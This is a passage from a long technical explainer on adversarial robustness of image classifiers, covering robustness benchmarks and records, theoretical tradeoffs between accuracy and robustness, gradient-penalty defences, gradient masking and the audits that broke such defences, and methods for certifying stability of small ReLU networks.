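According to the formula, robust accuracy should level off near 90%, and getting close to that would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors available in 2024. That is hundreds of millions of times the computation of the largest run, so a small error in the formula could change the forecast a great deal. The forecast also assumes that the kind of network and training stay the same.

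As a check, three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled the best network. On average, they recognised the original class in about 64% of them. If people got all the other attacked images right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the forecast plateau. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed their original class. Without these, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

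Three colleagues are a small and biased sample, and the two 90% figures may match partly by luck. But the invalid images are a real problem for the benchmark. At the usual budget of 8/255, the changes made in attacking an ordinary network are invisible or nearly so, but attacks on a robust network sometimes turn the image into a picture of something else. So part of the remaining robust error consists of answers that a person would also give.

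### The current records

RobustBench still ranked this network first on CIFAR-10 in April 2026, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranked it first too in June. The runner-up is the same trained network with a filter that removes small variations from its internal values. It scored 75.28% on AutoAttack, but an attack that accounted for the filter lowered its score to 73.10%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, RobustBench's leader has only 42.66% robust accuracy and 75.22% clean accuracy.

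The usual ImageNet budget is half as large, at 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 robust networks that RobustBench listed for four benchmarks. The best ImageNet entry had an AutoAttack score of 62.12% and a clean accuracy of 78.80%. It uses the same kind of filter as the CIFAR-10 runner-up, so an attack that accounted for the filter might lower its score too.

A network outside that list did much better. Wang, Li and colleagues reported a clean accuracy of 83.9% and a robust accuracy of 71.0%, also measured with AutoAttack, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024). Their network has about a billion parameters, and they trained it on a collection of more than a billion captioned pictures from the web.

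To make this feasible, they did most of the training on shrunken images with a two-step attack, then used larger images and a three-step attack in a short second stage. In a trial with a smaller network, trained against only a single-step attack in the first stage, the second stage raised accuracy under PGD from 39.3% to 52.5%. A weak attack is evidently enough for most of the training if a stronger one follows. The largest run took about 12 times as much computation as the previous best result, and they estimate it would have taken about 250 times as much without these savings.

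Their accuracy was still rising at the largest scale they tried, which is a reason not to apply the 90% figure to photographs in general. This doesn't contradict the plateau Bartoldson and colleagues found, which was on a different dataset at twice the budget.

### Changes that the network did not train on

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes allowed by the threat model used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network held up well against changes within its training budget of 0.3, but its accuracy dropped sharply just beyond that budget.

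Protection does carry over to some other norms. Wang and colleagues trained their ImageNet network only against L-infinity changes, but it also kept 70.4% accuracy against L2 changes of length 2. Against L1 changes of up to 75, it kept 46.7%, about 13 points above the previous best for networks trained only on L-infinity changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of the individual changes. In a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, an L-infinity attacker who changes every number by the full 4/255 makes a change with an L1 norm of about 2,360. The L1 attacker is limited to about a thirtieth of that, but can concentrate it on a few pixels, and the network's training did not include such concentrated changes.

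RobustBench also tests networks on corruptions such as noise, blur and fog, which aren't designed to fool a particular network. One CIFAR-10 network trained against L-infinity changes classified 82.82% of the corrupted pictures correctly. An older copy of the leaderboard at Ecosyste.ms lists 73.46% for a smaller ordinary network and 89.09% for a network trained on randomly distorted pictures but no attacks. Training on random distortions is therefore a better option for someone worried about fog rather than attackers, and it takes much less computation.

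On ImageNet, adversarial training didn't help even that much. An L-infinity-trained network classified 34.60% of the corrupted pictures correctly, against 38.12% for an ordinary network of a different design. Both kept about half of their clean accuracy, so the robust network did worse mainly because its clean accuracy was lower.

### How much accuracy robust networks give up

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with other robust networks, which hides how much clean accuracy they lose. Bunzel compared their clean accuracy with that of ordinary networks. The table gives the average shortfall in percentage points. The last column covers only the robust networks for which an ordinary network of exactly the same design has a published accuracy.

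| Benchmark | Shortfall against the best ordinary network | Shortfall against the same design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Comparing a robust network with the best ordinary network exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by making a network robust, because the ordinary network may have a better design and far more training data. Comparing networks of the same design can understate the loss. Many robust CIFAR-10 networks learned from millions of extra or generated pictures, while their ordinary counterparts had only the standard training set. An ordinary network trained on the same extra pictures might well have a larger lead in accuracy.

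The shortfall in clean accuracy has shrunk over the years. On CIFAR-10, the ten most robust networks average 5.9 points below the best ordinary one, but on ImageNet the gap is still 13.1 points. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one narrows the gap a little. RobustBench lists one such pair with 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy, whereas a single robust network of the same design has 93.25% and 70.69%.

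Aiming for a weaker form of robustness might also reduce the drawbacks of adversarial training. In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) aim for a network that resists most random changes to an image, and accept that a few chosen changes will still fool it. During training, their attack adds random noise at every step, and the loss gives slightly less weight to the images that the attack damages most. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The last column is the share of random changes the network withstood at a noise scale of 0.2, the largest they tried.

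| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Random changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.75% | 0.00% | 16.36% |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 82.00% | 45.80% | 77.03% |
| Probabilistic | 82.44% | 32.53% | 80.62% |

Aiming for the weaker goal hardly reduced the loss of clean accuracy or the computation required. Compared with ordinary PGD training, the new method lost 13 points of accuracy under attack and gained less than 4 under noise, while clean accuracy stayed almost the same. It still needs repeated gradient steps for every training image. Ordinary PGD training already provided most of the protection against noise.

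The reweighting probably explains little of the difference. At a strength of 0.001, the example value given, an image with a loss of 5 gets only about 0.5% less weight than one with a loss of zero. When the researchers removed the reweighting, this network still withstood 79.81% of the random changes.

### Must a robust classifier be less accurate?

These drawbacks were all observed in experiments, and better methods might remove them. But Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed a problem in which no method can achieve both high accuracy and high robustness.

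The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 3y/√d and a standard deviation of 1. If d is 3,072, the mean is 0.054 in the direction of the label, and a single weak feature has the same sign as the label about 52% of the time.

The average of the weak features has the same mean as each one, 3/√d in the direction of the label, but its standard deviation is only 1/√d. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and a classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker shifts every weak feature by 6/√d, or about 0.11, against the label, the mean moves to three standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy drops to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong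 feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.11 can't turn +1 into −1.

No combination of features avoids this tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with error δ on clean inputs has an accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier that is 99% accurate on clean inputs can therefore be at most 19% accurate under the attack.

The proof compares attacked +1 examples with ordinary −1 examples. The attack gives the weak features of a +1 example exactly the same distribution as those of an untouched −1 example. An attacked +1 example whose strong feature is right therefore looks just like an ordinary −1 example whose strong feature is wrong. The classifier has to give both the same answer, which is wrong for one of them. The strong feature is right in 95% of attacked examples and wrong in 5% of ordinary ones, a ratio of 19 to 1.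 The argument doesn't depend on the classifier being a neural network or on a shortage of data.

It does depend on the attacker making the two classes indistinguishable, apart from a feature that is sometimes wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, checked whether real image classes come that close. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images from different classes had an L-infinity distance of about 0.21, or 54 levels. Changing each image by 8 levels can close only 16 of those. In the other three collections they measured, the classes were also more than twice the usual budget apart.

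Yang and colleagues proved that whenever classes are more than twice the budget apart, a classifier exists that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the class that contains the nearest possible image. Changing an image within the budget can't change its classification, because the image stays closer to its own class than to any other. The classifier's scores can also change gradually between classes. The researchers concluded that current training methods cause the lost accuracy, either because they don't make networks smooth enough or because the smoothness doesn't carry over to new images.

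Their theorem doesn't provide a way to find such a classifier. Its construction requires the nearest *possible* cat image, and nobody has a list of all possible cat images. Using the nearest training image instead, compared pixel by pixel, correctly classifies fewer than half of CIFAR-10's test images. The distances were also measured in finite collections of images, and larger collections would contain closer pairs.

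Bartoldson and colleagues' invalid images look to a person like something other than their original label. The benchmark still counts only the original label as correct, so Yang and colleagues' ideal classifier would score 100% on CIFAR-10, even with these images included. The predicted plateau near 90% is therefore not a mathematical limit on the score, although Bartoldson and colleagues state that perfect robustness is impossible. But a classifier that agreed with people couldn't score 100%, because people change their answers on the invalid images.

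Robustness provably reduces accuracy when the allowed perturbations make classes overlap. On the standard image datasets, the robust networks trained so far have also been less accurate, but this loss has not been proved unavoidable.

### The need for more data

Even when an accurate and robust classifier exists, learning it may take more examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form round, bell-shaped clouds in d dimensions. When the clouds are of a suitable width, a single labelled example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% clean accuracy. To resist an L-infinity budget of ε, any learning method at all needs a number of examples that grows at least as fast as

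ε² · √d / log d.

A simple case helps show why adversarial training needs extra examples. Each example has 3,072 inputs, and each input has a standard deviation of 3.7. Its mean is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. Which class has the positive mean varies from input to input, and the learner doesn't know the pattern. The learner multiplies one training example by its label (+1 or −1) and uses the result as its weights. On new examples, the score for the correct class averages about 3,070, with a standard deviation of about 790, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time.

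The weights are mostly noise, however. Their ideal size is 1, but their average size is about 3.1. These random errors largely cancel on ordinary examples, but an attacker can exploit every one of them. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker lowers the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, or about 4,700, and accuracy falls to about 2%. If the learner averages 20 examples instead, the average weight size is about 1.1. The attacker can then lower the score by only about 1,700, and accuracy stays above 99.9%.

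The factor √d is about 55 for CIFAR-10 and 388 for ImageNet photographs of the usual size. These numbers are only a rough guide to how the requirement might grow, since the theorem leaves out constants and photographs don't form round clouds. The result also depends on the kind of data. For inputs that take only two values, much like MNIST's black and white pixels, Schmidt and colleagues found that a classifier needs no extra examples if it first rounds each input to the nearer value.

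The theorem fits well with the gains from added images in practice. It also fits well with a result by Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), who proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that the extra examples in the bell-curve model don't need labels. A learner can label them with its accurate but fragile classifier and then train on them.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly takes many more parameters than merely fitting it. If a function with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, then, leaving out constants and logarithms,

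Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n · d / p).

The theorem has three main assumptions. The inputs must come from one or more distributions with the concentration of measure found in high-dimensional spheres. The labels must contain some noise, and the function must fit the training labels more closely than the true pattern does, which means it has memorised part of the noise. The function's parameters must not be extremely large, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the function.

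The proof is a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L typically varies by only about L/√d over most of a cloud, so the probability that any one such function matches the noise in n labels is tiny, roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains about e^p noticeably different functions, again leaving out logarithms. For at least one of them to match the noise, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

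For CIFAR-10's training set, nd is 50,000 × 3,072, or about 154 million. About 50,000 parameters could be enough to fit the labels, but the bound would then be √3,072, or about 55. It would fall to 3.7 with 11 million parameters, about the size of a ResNet18, and to 1 with 154 million. Only the ratios between these bounds mean much, because the formula leaves out constants. For ImageNet's 1.28 million training images at the usual resolution, nd is about 190 billion, far more than the billion parameters in Wang and colleagues' largest network.

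These figures are probably too pessimistic for photographs, which vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels. If the relevant dimension were 20, as in Salvatore and colleagues' measurements of single classes, nd for CIFAR-10 would be only a million. The theorem also applies only to networks that fit the noise. Rice and colleagues' early stopping may work partly by preventing this, and a network that sees each generated picture only about once has little chance to memorise its label.

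Where the law applies, it shows that a network must be large to memorise its training data smoothly. It doesn't prove that a small network must have adversarial examples, because a large Lipschitz constant means only that the function is steep somewhere, which may not be near any test image. The clearest evidence that robust networks must be large still comes from experiments, such as those in which small networks learned nothing from PGD training.

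### The computing bill

Attacking every image during training takes a lot of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues put the compute for a training step with a 10-step attack at nine times that of an ordinary step. The larger networks and additional images increase the total further.

In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) constructed a classification problem in which a robust classifier exists and a modest number of examples is enough to identify it. They proved that no efficient algorithm can find that classifier by learning only from averages over the data, as most practical methods roughly do. An accurate but fragile classifier for the same problem is easy to find. Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is hard in this way. By their own estimate, Wang and colleagues cut the computation for their largest run about twentyfold by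 using smaller pictures and weaker attacks for most of it, so at least some of the computation is due to the method rather than the problem.

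## Which other ways of smoothing a network were tried, and did they hold up?

Adversarial training involves attacking the network at every step, which takes many extra passes through it. An approach that takes less computation is to penalise sensitivity directly, by adding a term to the loss that grows when small changes in the input have large effects.

Gradient penalties are older than research on adversarial images. *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* (Drucker and Le Cun, 1992) penalized the size of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, to help networks do better on new data. Double backpropagation uses two backward passes. The first computes this gradient, and the second computes how each weight affects its size. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Ross and Doshi-Velez, 2017) tested the method as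 a defence against adversarial examples.

### Penalising the slope

If the loss were a straight line across the whole perturbation budget, an L-infinity attacker could raise it by at most ε times the L1 norm of its gradient. This suggests training on

loss(x, y) + λ · ε · ‖∇ₓ loss(x, y)‖₁,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ = 1 and a truly straight loss, this would be the same as adversarial training, without any search for the worst change. The right norm for the penalty depends on the attack, as *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) explains. L-infinity attacks call for the L1 norm, and L2 attacks for the L2 norm.

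Ross and Doshi-Velez penalised the squared L2 norm of the input gradient in small networks that recognised digits and letters. These networks did well against attacks designed for other networks, but seemed vulnerable to attacks designed for them. The accuracy figures came only from single-step attacks, so they were weak evidence of robustness.

A small loss gradient can be misleading because cross-entropy flattens out once a network is very confident, even if its logits still change steeply. A Jacobian penalty can instead be applied to the logits. It adds up the squares of the rates at which each logit changes with each input number, a total of 30,720 rates for a CIFAR-10 image. Like Kent's ratio, this penalty falls if the network shrinks all its logits. Only the ordinary loss counteracts this, because it is lower when the network is more confident in the right answer.

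### Flat at the image, steep nearby

Both penalties measure sensitivity only at the training image itself. Suppose that a change of size r raises the loss by

g · r + ½ · ν · r²,

where g is the slope at the image and ν is the curvature, and that the label flips once the loss has risen by 1. With a slope of 1 and no curvature, the attacker needs a change of 1. With a slope of 0 and a curvature of 8, the loss rises by 4r², so a change of 0.5 is enough. The second loss is perfectly flat at the image and has a gradient penalty of zero, yet the attacker needs only half as large a change.

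Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, found that adversarial training greatly reduces this curvature. They attacked a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 4/255. Before adversarial training, its accuracy was 38.0% under a single-step attack but 0.2% under 20 rounds of PGD. After brief adversarial training, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. When the loss is nearly straight, repeating the step gains the attacker little. This result is compatible with Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation of fragility, because a straight loss makes a network fragile only if it is also steep.

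They then penalised curvature directly, by comparing the gradient at each image with the gradient a short step away:

‖∇ₓ loss(x + hz) − ∇ₓ loss(x)‖².

Here h is the step length and z is a direction in which the loss tends to curve strongly. A wide ResNet trained this way reached 41.4% accuracy under 20 rounds of PGD at 8/255, compared with 45.8% for Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network.

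Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, combined slope and curvature in one bound. For every change δ within the budget,

|loss(x + δ) − loss(x)| ≤ |δ · ∇ₓ loss(x)| + γ,

where γ is the largest gap anywhere in the budget between the true loss and its straight-line prediction. They penalised both terms. Estimating γ takes a search, but a few steps were enough. They also measured γ in adversarially trained networks and found values of around 10 after training with one or two PGD steps, but around 0.1 after training with four or more. Training against a weak attack had made the loss crooked, which misleads that attack without removing the adversarial examples.

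"Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization" reports 52.81% robust accuracy for its CIFAR-10 network under the strongest attack it tested, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training and 50.53% for TRADES with the same network design. On ImageNet, its method reached 47% robust accuracy against pixel changes of up to 4/255, and training was five times faster than adversarial training.

The plain slope penalty later did much better than these arguments would lead us to expect. In *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) applied it to a Swin transformer, a type of vision transformer, and tested the network on ImageNet with AutoAttack.

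| Training | Clean accuracy | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% |
| Adversarial, 3-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% |

The penalised network never saw an altered image in training, and each training step took 63% of the time of an adversarial one. It falls further behind as the budget grows, as one would expect if the straight-line approximation gets worse with distance. (The other network also had the advantage of training at exactly 4/255.)

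The main reason for the improvement seems to be the activation function, which each unit applies to its input. ReLU has a kink at zero, so the gradient of a ReLU network can jump when the input changes slightly. With ReLU, a ResNet-50 trained on the slope penalty reached only 6.8% robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy fell to 16.9%. With GELU, a smooth alternative, it reached 30.0% robust accuracy and 60.3% clean accuracy. Adversarial training gave about 32% robust accuracy with either function. The kink in ReLU may therefore have contributed as much to earlier failures of the slope penalty as the penalty itself.

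Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, computed a penalty from the weights without taking input gradients. On MNIST, training with this penalty matched 40-step adversarial training for changes of up to 1.2% of the image's L2 length, but did worse for larger changes.

### Penalising Lyapunov exponents

Penalising a network's finite-time Lyapunov exponents is much like penalising its Jacobian, since both limit how far the network stretches small changes. Kuehn and Wöhrer tried this in *Tracking Finite-Time Lyapunov Exponents to Robustify Neural ODEs*. In a neural ODE, the internal state changes continuously according to a differential equation instead of jumping from layer to layer. Their training loss was

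ordinary loss + c · average of max(λ(x), 0.05),

where λ(x) is the largest exponent at input x and c sets the strength of the penalty. Exponents below 0.05 add nothing extra.

The data were 4,000 points in a plane, arranged in two interlocking half-moons. Penalising the exponents over the network's full depth hardly changed its classifications, because the final layer magnified the smaller differences again. Penalising only the early part of the network worked better. The zone where the network was 40% to 60% confident widened, and a ridge of high exponents near the centre faded.

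Kuehn and Wöhrer regard this as an improvement in robustness, but they report no accuracy under attack and leave images to future work. A wider zone of doubt could help flag suspicious inputs, but the label still flips in the middle of the zone, and the line where it flips may be no further from the data than before. Rahnama, Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Robust Design of Deep Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, used a different part of Lyapunov's work, the theory of stable systems, to limit how much each layer can amplify a change in its input.

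### Defensive distillation and hidden gradients

Defensive distillation, introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot et al., 2016), seemed for a while to solve the problem. Papernot and colleagues trained one network with its logits divided by a constant T, the temperature, before the softmax. They then trained a second network of the same design to reproduce the first one's confidences at the same temperature, and used this second network without dividing its logits. In one of their tests, the attack's success rate fell from 95% to less than 0.5%.

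A classifier with a single input number, x, shows what can go wrong. Suppose that x starts at 0 and the margin is 5 · (1 − x), so the label flips at x = 1. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy loss at the start is

5 / (1 + e⁵) ≈ 0.033,

which is enough to tell an attacker which way to go. Now multiply the logits by 50, roughly the effect of training at a temperature of 50 and then removing the division. The label still flips at x = 1, but the slope at the start becomes

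250 / (1 + e²⁵⁰) ≈ 10⁻¹⁰⁶.

Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the gradient to zero, so the attack never changes the input and the classifier looks perfectly robust. This is called gradient masking. The adversarial examples still exist, but the defence hides the gradients that the attack needs to find them.

Ross and Doshi-Velez saw this happen on MNIST. The single-step attack usually returned a distilled network's digits unchanged, but changes computed using other networks fooled the distilled network. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, based their attacks on the gap between the logits instead of the usual loss. In the example above, that gap has a slope of −250 everywhere, so it always shows which way to change the input. Their attacks succeeded on every image they tried, with or without distillation.

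Masking can also occur without any defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured gradients in an ordinary ResNet-50 that classified 0.25% of ImageNet images correctly under ten steps of PGD. The gradient's average L1 norm was 0.03 on those images and about 3,000 on images where the attack succeeded. AutoAttack, which doesn't rely on that gradient alone, reduced the network's accuracy to zero.

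### Two audits

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The nine included every defence that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network, except those with mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly, without altering inputs more than the original papers allowed. Four ended with 0% accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on masking, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

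Athalye and colleagues used a different method against each kind of masking. Some defences rounded or otherwise processed the image in a way that has no useful gradient. For these, they ran the processing step normally in the forward direction but treated it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences that passed the image through a long optimisation loop, they rewrote the problem so that they could compute the gradient without going through the loop.

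They also listed signs that a defence masks gradients. It probably does if a single-step attack beats an iterated one, or if an attack without access to the gradients beats one with access. It is also suspicious if random search finds errors that PGD misses, or if allowing larger changes to the input doesn't help the attacker. With no limit on those changes, any attack that works properly should succeed every time.

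Two years later, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke thirteen more defences from leading conferences. Researchers knew about masking by then, and those who proposed the thirteen defences had tried to test them with adapted attacks. No single strategy broke all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that such testing cannot be fully automated.

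An attack is a search, and each defence can obstruct it in a different way. If a defence adds a detector that rejects suspicious images, for example, the attack has to fool both the detector and the classifier. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) recounts that Carlini and Wagner evaded ten such detectors in 2017. A tester therefore has to work out which part of the defence stops the attack, then find a way around it. A defence fails if even one attack works, but researchers who test their own defence have little incentive to keep looking once their first attacks fail.

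### A standard test

Part of the problem was simply careless tuning, which a standard test can fix. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They begin with steps twice as long as the budget and halve them when progress slows, then resume from the best image so far. One uses cross-entropy. The other uses a ratio of logits, which for a correctly classified image is

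−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃),

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest logits in order. Logits of 10, 8 and 2 give −0.25, and so do logits of 500, 400 and 100. Scaling up the logits, as distillation does, therefore can't hide this signal. The third attack looks for the nearest point across the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients at all and tries up to 5,000 changes per image.

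Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. A version that needs slightly more compute gave a lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but one case. For 13 networks, the standard version lowered the figure by more than 10 percentage points. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test. It doesn't replace attacks built for a particular defence, like the one that lowered the score of RobustBench's runner-up on CIFAR-10.

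AutoAttack also tests only one budget at a time. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (July 2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues instead combined attacks that look for the smallest harmful change to each image. The sizes of these changes give a curve of robust accuracy at every budget. An automatic procedure chose the combination using 17 networks, and they tested it on 13 others.

With their largest compute allowance, their curves were at least as close as AutoAttack's to the best result from all the attacks in their pool on 12 of the 13 networks for L2 changes, and on 10 for L-infinity changes. The largest drop on ImageNet was from 20.3% accuracy under AutoAttack to 15.5%, for a network from Rodríguez-Muñoz's work at the usual L2 budget. At the usual L-infinity budgets, AutoAttack lowered accuracy by 0.2 points more on average. This is reassuring about the L-infinity scores on RobustBench, because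 two quite different sets of attacks gave nearly the same results.

The curves also show how much a network's rank depends on the chosen budget. Across the L2 budgets tested on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 networks moved at least five places in the ranking. But all the new attacks use gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their test can't fairly assess defences that hide gradients.

### Cleaning the image and combining scales

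Another approach keeps the classifier unchanged and cleans the image before classifying it. Two of the nine defences in Athalye and colleagues' audit did this with generative models, which learn to produce realistic images. Diffusion models later made the idea much more attractive. They learn to turn noise into a realistic picture by removing the noise in many small steps. The defence adds enough random noise to the image to drown out the attacker's change, uses the model to remove the noise, and classifies the result.

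Nie and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, reported about 71% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This defence is hard to test because it is random and the gradient has to pass through a long chain of cleaning steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacked it with better gradients, averaged over many random draws. Robust accuracy fell to about 47%, which is still far above an undefended network's but no longer better than good adversarial training.

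In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined many predictions about the same image. Their network received noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and also made predictions from its intermediate layers. A voting rule kept any single prediction from dominating. They reported about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training. Attacks on the network produced changes that looked like the target class, which seemed to show that it relied on patterns people recognise.

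In *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) re-evaluated the defence. They found that the randomness and the voting rule had masked the gradients, and that standard adaptive techniques reduced robust accuracy to below 15% on both datasets. The defence had passed AutoAttack, but it failed for reasons that Athalye and colleagues had described six years earlier.

### Which gains survived?

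The table compares some of the first reported results on CIFAR-10, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255, with later and stronger tests.

| Defence | First report | Later test |
|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training | 45.8% | 44.5% |
| Diffusion cleaning | about 71% | about 47% |
| Multi-scale ensemble | about 72% | below 15% |

Qin and colleagues supplied the later figure for adversarial training. They also retested a published network trained with the curvature penalty, which scored 39.8% under a weak attack and 37.6% under their strongest. Its robustness is modest, but most of it appears to be real. The local-linearity penalty and the slope penalty, the latter used with smooth activation functions, have also done well under strong attacks, although the best adversarially trained networks remain ahead. The Lyapunov penalty has not yet been tested against strong attacks.

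The methods that held up change the network's weights and leave an ordinary classifier that an attacker can easily differentiate. Most of the defences that failed badly added something that obstructed the attacker, such as rounding, randomness or a long chain of processing. There is therefore good reason to distrust a large reported gain from such a defence until someone other than its inventors has tried to break it. Even for an ordinary classifier, a gain of a few points deserves some caution, since a different attack can easily lower the score by that much.

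## How can a classifier's stability be proved?

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no change within the budget alters the label, so it rules out even attacks that nobody has invented yet.

A verifier is a program that searches for such proofs. Given enough time, a complete verifier always finds either a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may answer "unknown". Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and that have a certificate. Better verifiers can only raise this figure. The true robust accuracy lies between it and the accuracy measured under attack. (The certificates in this section are deterministic. Another kind, based on random noise, holds only with a stated confidence.)

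### Bounds on a tiny network

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.05

A positive y means one class and a negative y the other. At the input (0.6, 0.2), y is 0.15. Can an attacker who may change each coordinate by up to 0.05 make y negative?

The simplest way to check is interval bound propagation, which works out the lowest and highest possible value of every number in the network, layer by layer:

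- x₁ lies between 0.55 and 0.65, and x₂ between 0.15 and 0.25.
- h₁ lies between 0.30 and 0.50.
- h₂ lies between 0.20 and 0.40.
- y lies between 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.05 = −0.05 and 0.50 − 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.35.

The lower bound is negative, so this proves nothing. But it is too pessimistic, because h₁ is lowest when x₁ is 0.55 and h₂ is highest when x₁ is 0.65, and x₁ can't have both values at once. A better method keeps track of how each unit depends on the inputs. Both ReLUs receive positive numbers throughout the budget, so they leave their inputs unchanged, and

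y = (x₁ − x₂) − (x₁ + x₂ − 0.5) + 0.05 = 0.55 − 2x₂.

The x₁ terms cancel, and y lies between 0.05 and 0.25. It is always positive, which proves that the label can't change.

### When a ReLU may be on or off

That calculation was easy because neither ReLU could switch off. If we move the input to (0.4, 0.1) and change the constant in y from 0.05 to −0.17, the number going into h₂ ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, so this ReLU is off for some of the allowed inputs and on for others.

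An exact method can treat the two cases separately. If the ReLU is off, y = x₁ − x₂ − 0.17. If it is on, y = 0.33 − 2x₂. In both cases y is at least 0.03, so the label is safe. But a network with 100 undecided ReLUs has up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, or about 10³⁰.

Reluplex, a solver that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits a ReLU into cases only when necessary. Integer programming gives each undecided ReLU a variable that must be 0 or 1, and can often rule out many combinations of these values at once. Katz and colleagues proved that complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount in *Lipschitz Thinking*. In the worst case, the running time of every known complete method, including these two, grows exponentially with the size of the network.

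Linear relaxation avoids the cases by replacing the ReLU with straight lines. For z between −0.1 and 0.1, ReLU(z) never rises above the line 0.5z + 0.05, which joins the two ends of its graph. Putting this line in place of h₂ gives

y ≥ 0.5x₁ − 1.5x₂ + 0.03 ≥ −0.02.

Intervals would give −0.07, and the true minimum is 0.03. The relaxation is closer, but it still doesn't prove the sign.

CROWN, a widely used method, applies such lines backwards from the output through every layer. Where it needs a lower bound on a ReLU, it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1. Its successor α-CROWN adjusts these slopes by gradient ascent to tighten the bound. β-CROWN adds branch and bound, which splits an undecided ReLU into "on" and "off" cases, computes new bounds for each, and splits again only where the bounds do not yet prove stability. The example needs only one split.

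Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, asked how good relaxations could get without splitting. The tightest relaxation that uses only a ReLU's input z and its output is a triangle, bounded above by the joining line and below by the lines 0 and z. They used more than 22 CPU-years to compute the best bounds that such triangles allow. These bounds did little to close the gap between the images on which PGD could fool the network and those that existing relaxations could certify, so a better algorithm of the same kind would hardly have helped.

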